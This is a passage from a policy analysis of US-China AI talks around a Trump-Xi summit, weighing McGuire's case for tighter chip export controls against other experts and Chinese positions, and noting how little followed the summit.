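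CCTV turned that suspicion into two conditions for the September talks. It wanted Washington to separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition", and to show that any rules applied equally to American companies. The Center for American Progress replied that the second condition was mostly met, because the United States had restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI while leaving Chinese open-weight models alone. But it also said that the administration kept its framework for reviewing models secret, which makes it hard to prove to China that the rules are applied fairly.

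#### Whether a larger American lead would help

McGuire is open to talks but wants them to be narrow and to exclude export controls, while the United States applies "maximum pressure" through much tighter chip controls. Before the Beijing summit, he estimated that China was eight months behind in AI and that tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. In his view, Beijing would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on its own AI in return for limits on America's, and would fear getting caught if it cheated.

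MacCarthy and Schonander object that this would turn the dialogue into something like arms control. They quote McGuire's words about agreements that would constrain Chinese AI as if he wanted the present talks to pursue them, but in that passage he was explaining why China was unlikely to accept such agreements, and he said that Trump should not seek one in Beijing. Their real disagreement with him is about the longer term. McGuire sees talks as preparation for binding limits, while MacCarthy and Schonander want a lasting exchange that might lead to "red lines" only after trust has grown.

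McGuire's plan has a weakness that he doesn't mention. He says China's AI policy is driven mainly by fear of falling further behind. A wider gap would increase that fear, and Beijing might respond by stealing more technology instead of negotiating. Cold War history gives his plan little support, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons in 1972, when the Soviets had nearly caught up.

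The Fudan paper questions whether the controls can work for long. It cites a Brookings report that found the controls could push China to build its own supply chain faster, and says that Chinese chips made up more than 41% of AI accelerator shipments within China in 2025. McGuire expected China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. The two figures are compatible, because China can supply a large share of its own market while producing very little by American standards. McGuire's figure is a better guide to who can train the largest models, and the Fudan figure to how quickly Chinese buyers are moving away from American chips.

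The administration has roughly followed McGuire's advice, keeping the talks narrow while tightening chip controls. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. But China can still buy H200s, the kind of loophole McGuire wants to close.

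Bessent told CNBC that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. In the same interview, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. According to EconoTimes, China has drafted its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, and the ministries behind them cite the risk that AI could escape control or spread improperly. The line that CCTV asked for is harder to draw when both governments justify trade restrictions on safety grounds.

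The experts differ little on measures as small as those Trump's words suggest. A voluntary exchange requires no promises, so it does not depend on Beijing's good faith, and McGuire's main condition is that chips stay off the agenda. His scepticism matters much more for measures that would require restraint from China.

### What followed the summit

The next exchange in the AI dialogue was due in November, but no session of officials seems to have been reported between 21 November and early December. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a date for a separate session. They may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange, since Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. If so, they met their deadline but published nothing to show that experts had compared any tests.

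It is unclear whether the incident channel has opened, or how far officials have got with the action plan mentioned in the Chinese readout. A government might keep a warning secret, so a lack of news would not prove that nobody had used the channel.

Trump's only known comment on the subject in this period came on 4 December, when he defended the name "super intelligence" without mentioning Xi or any particular safeguard.
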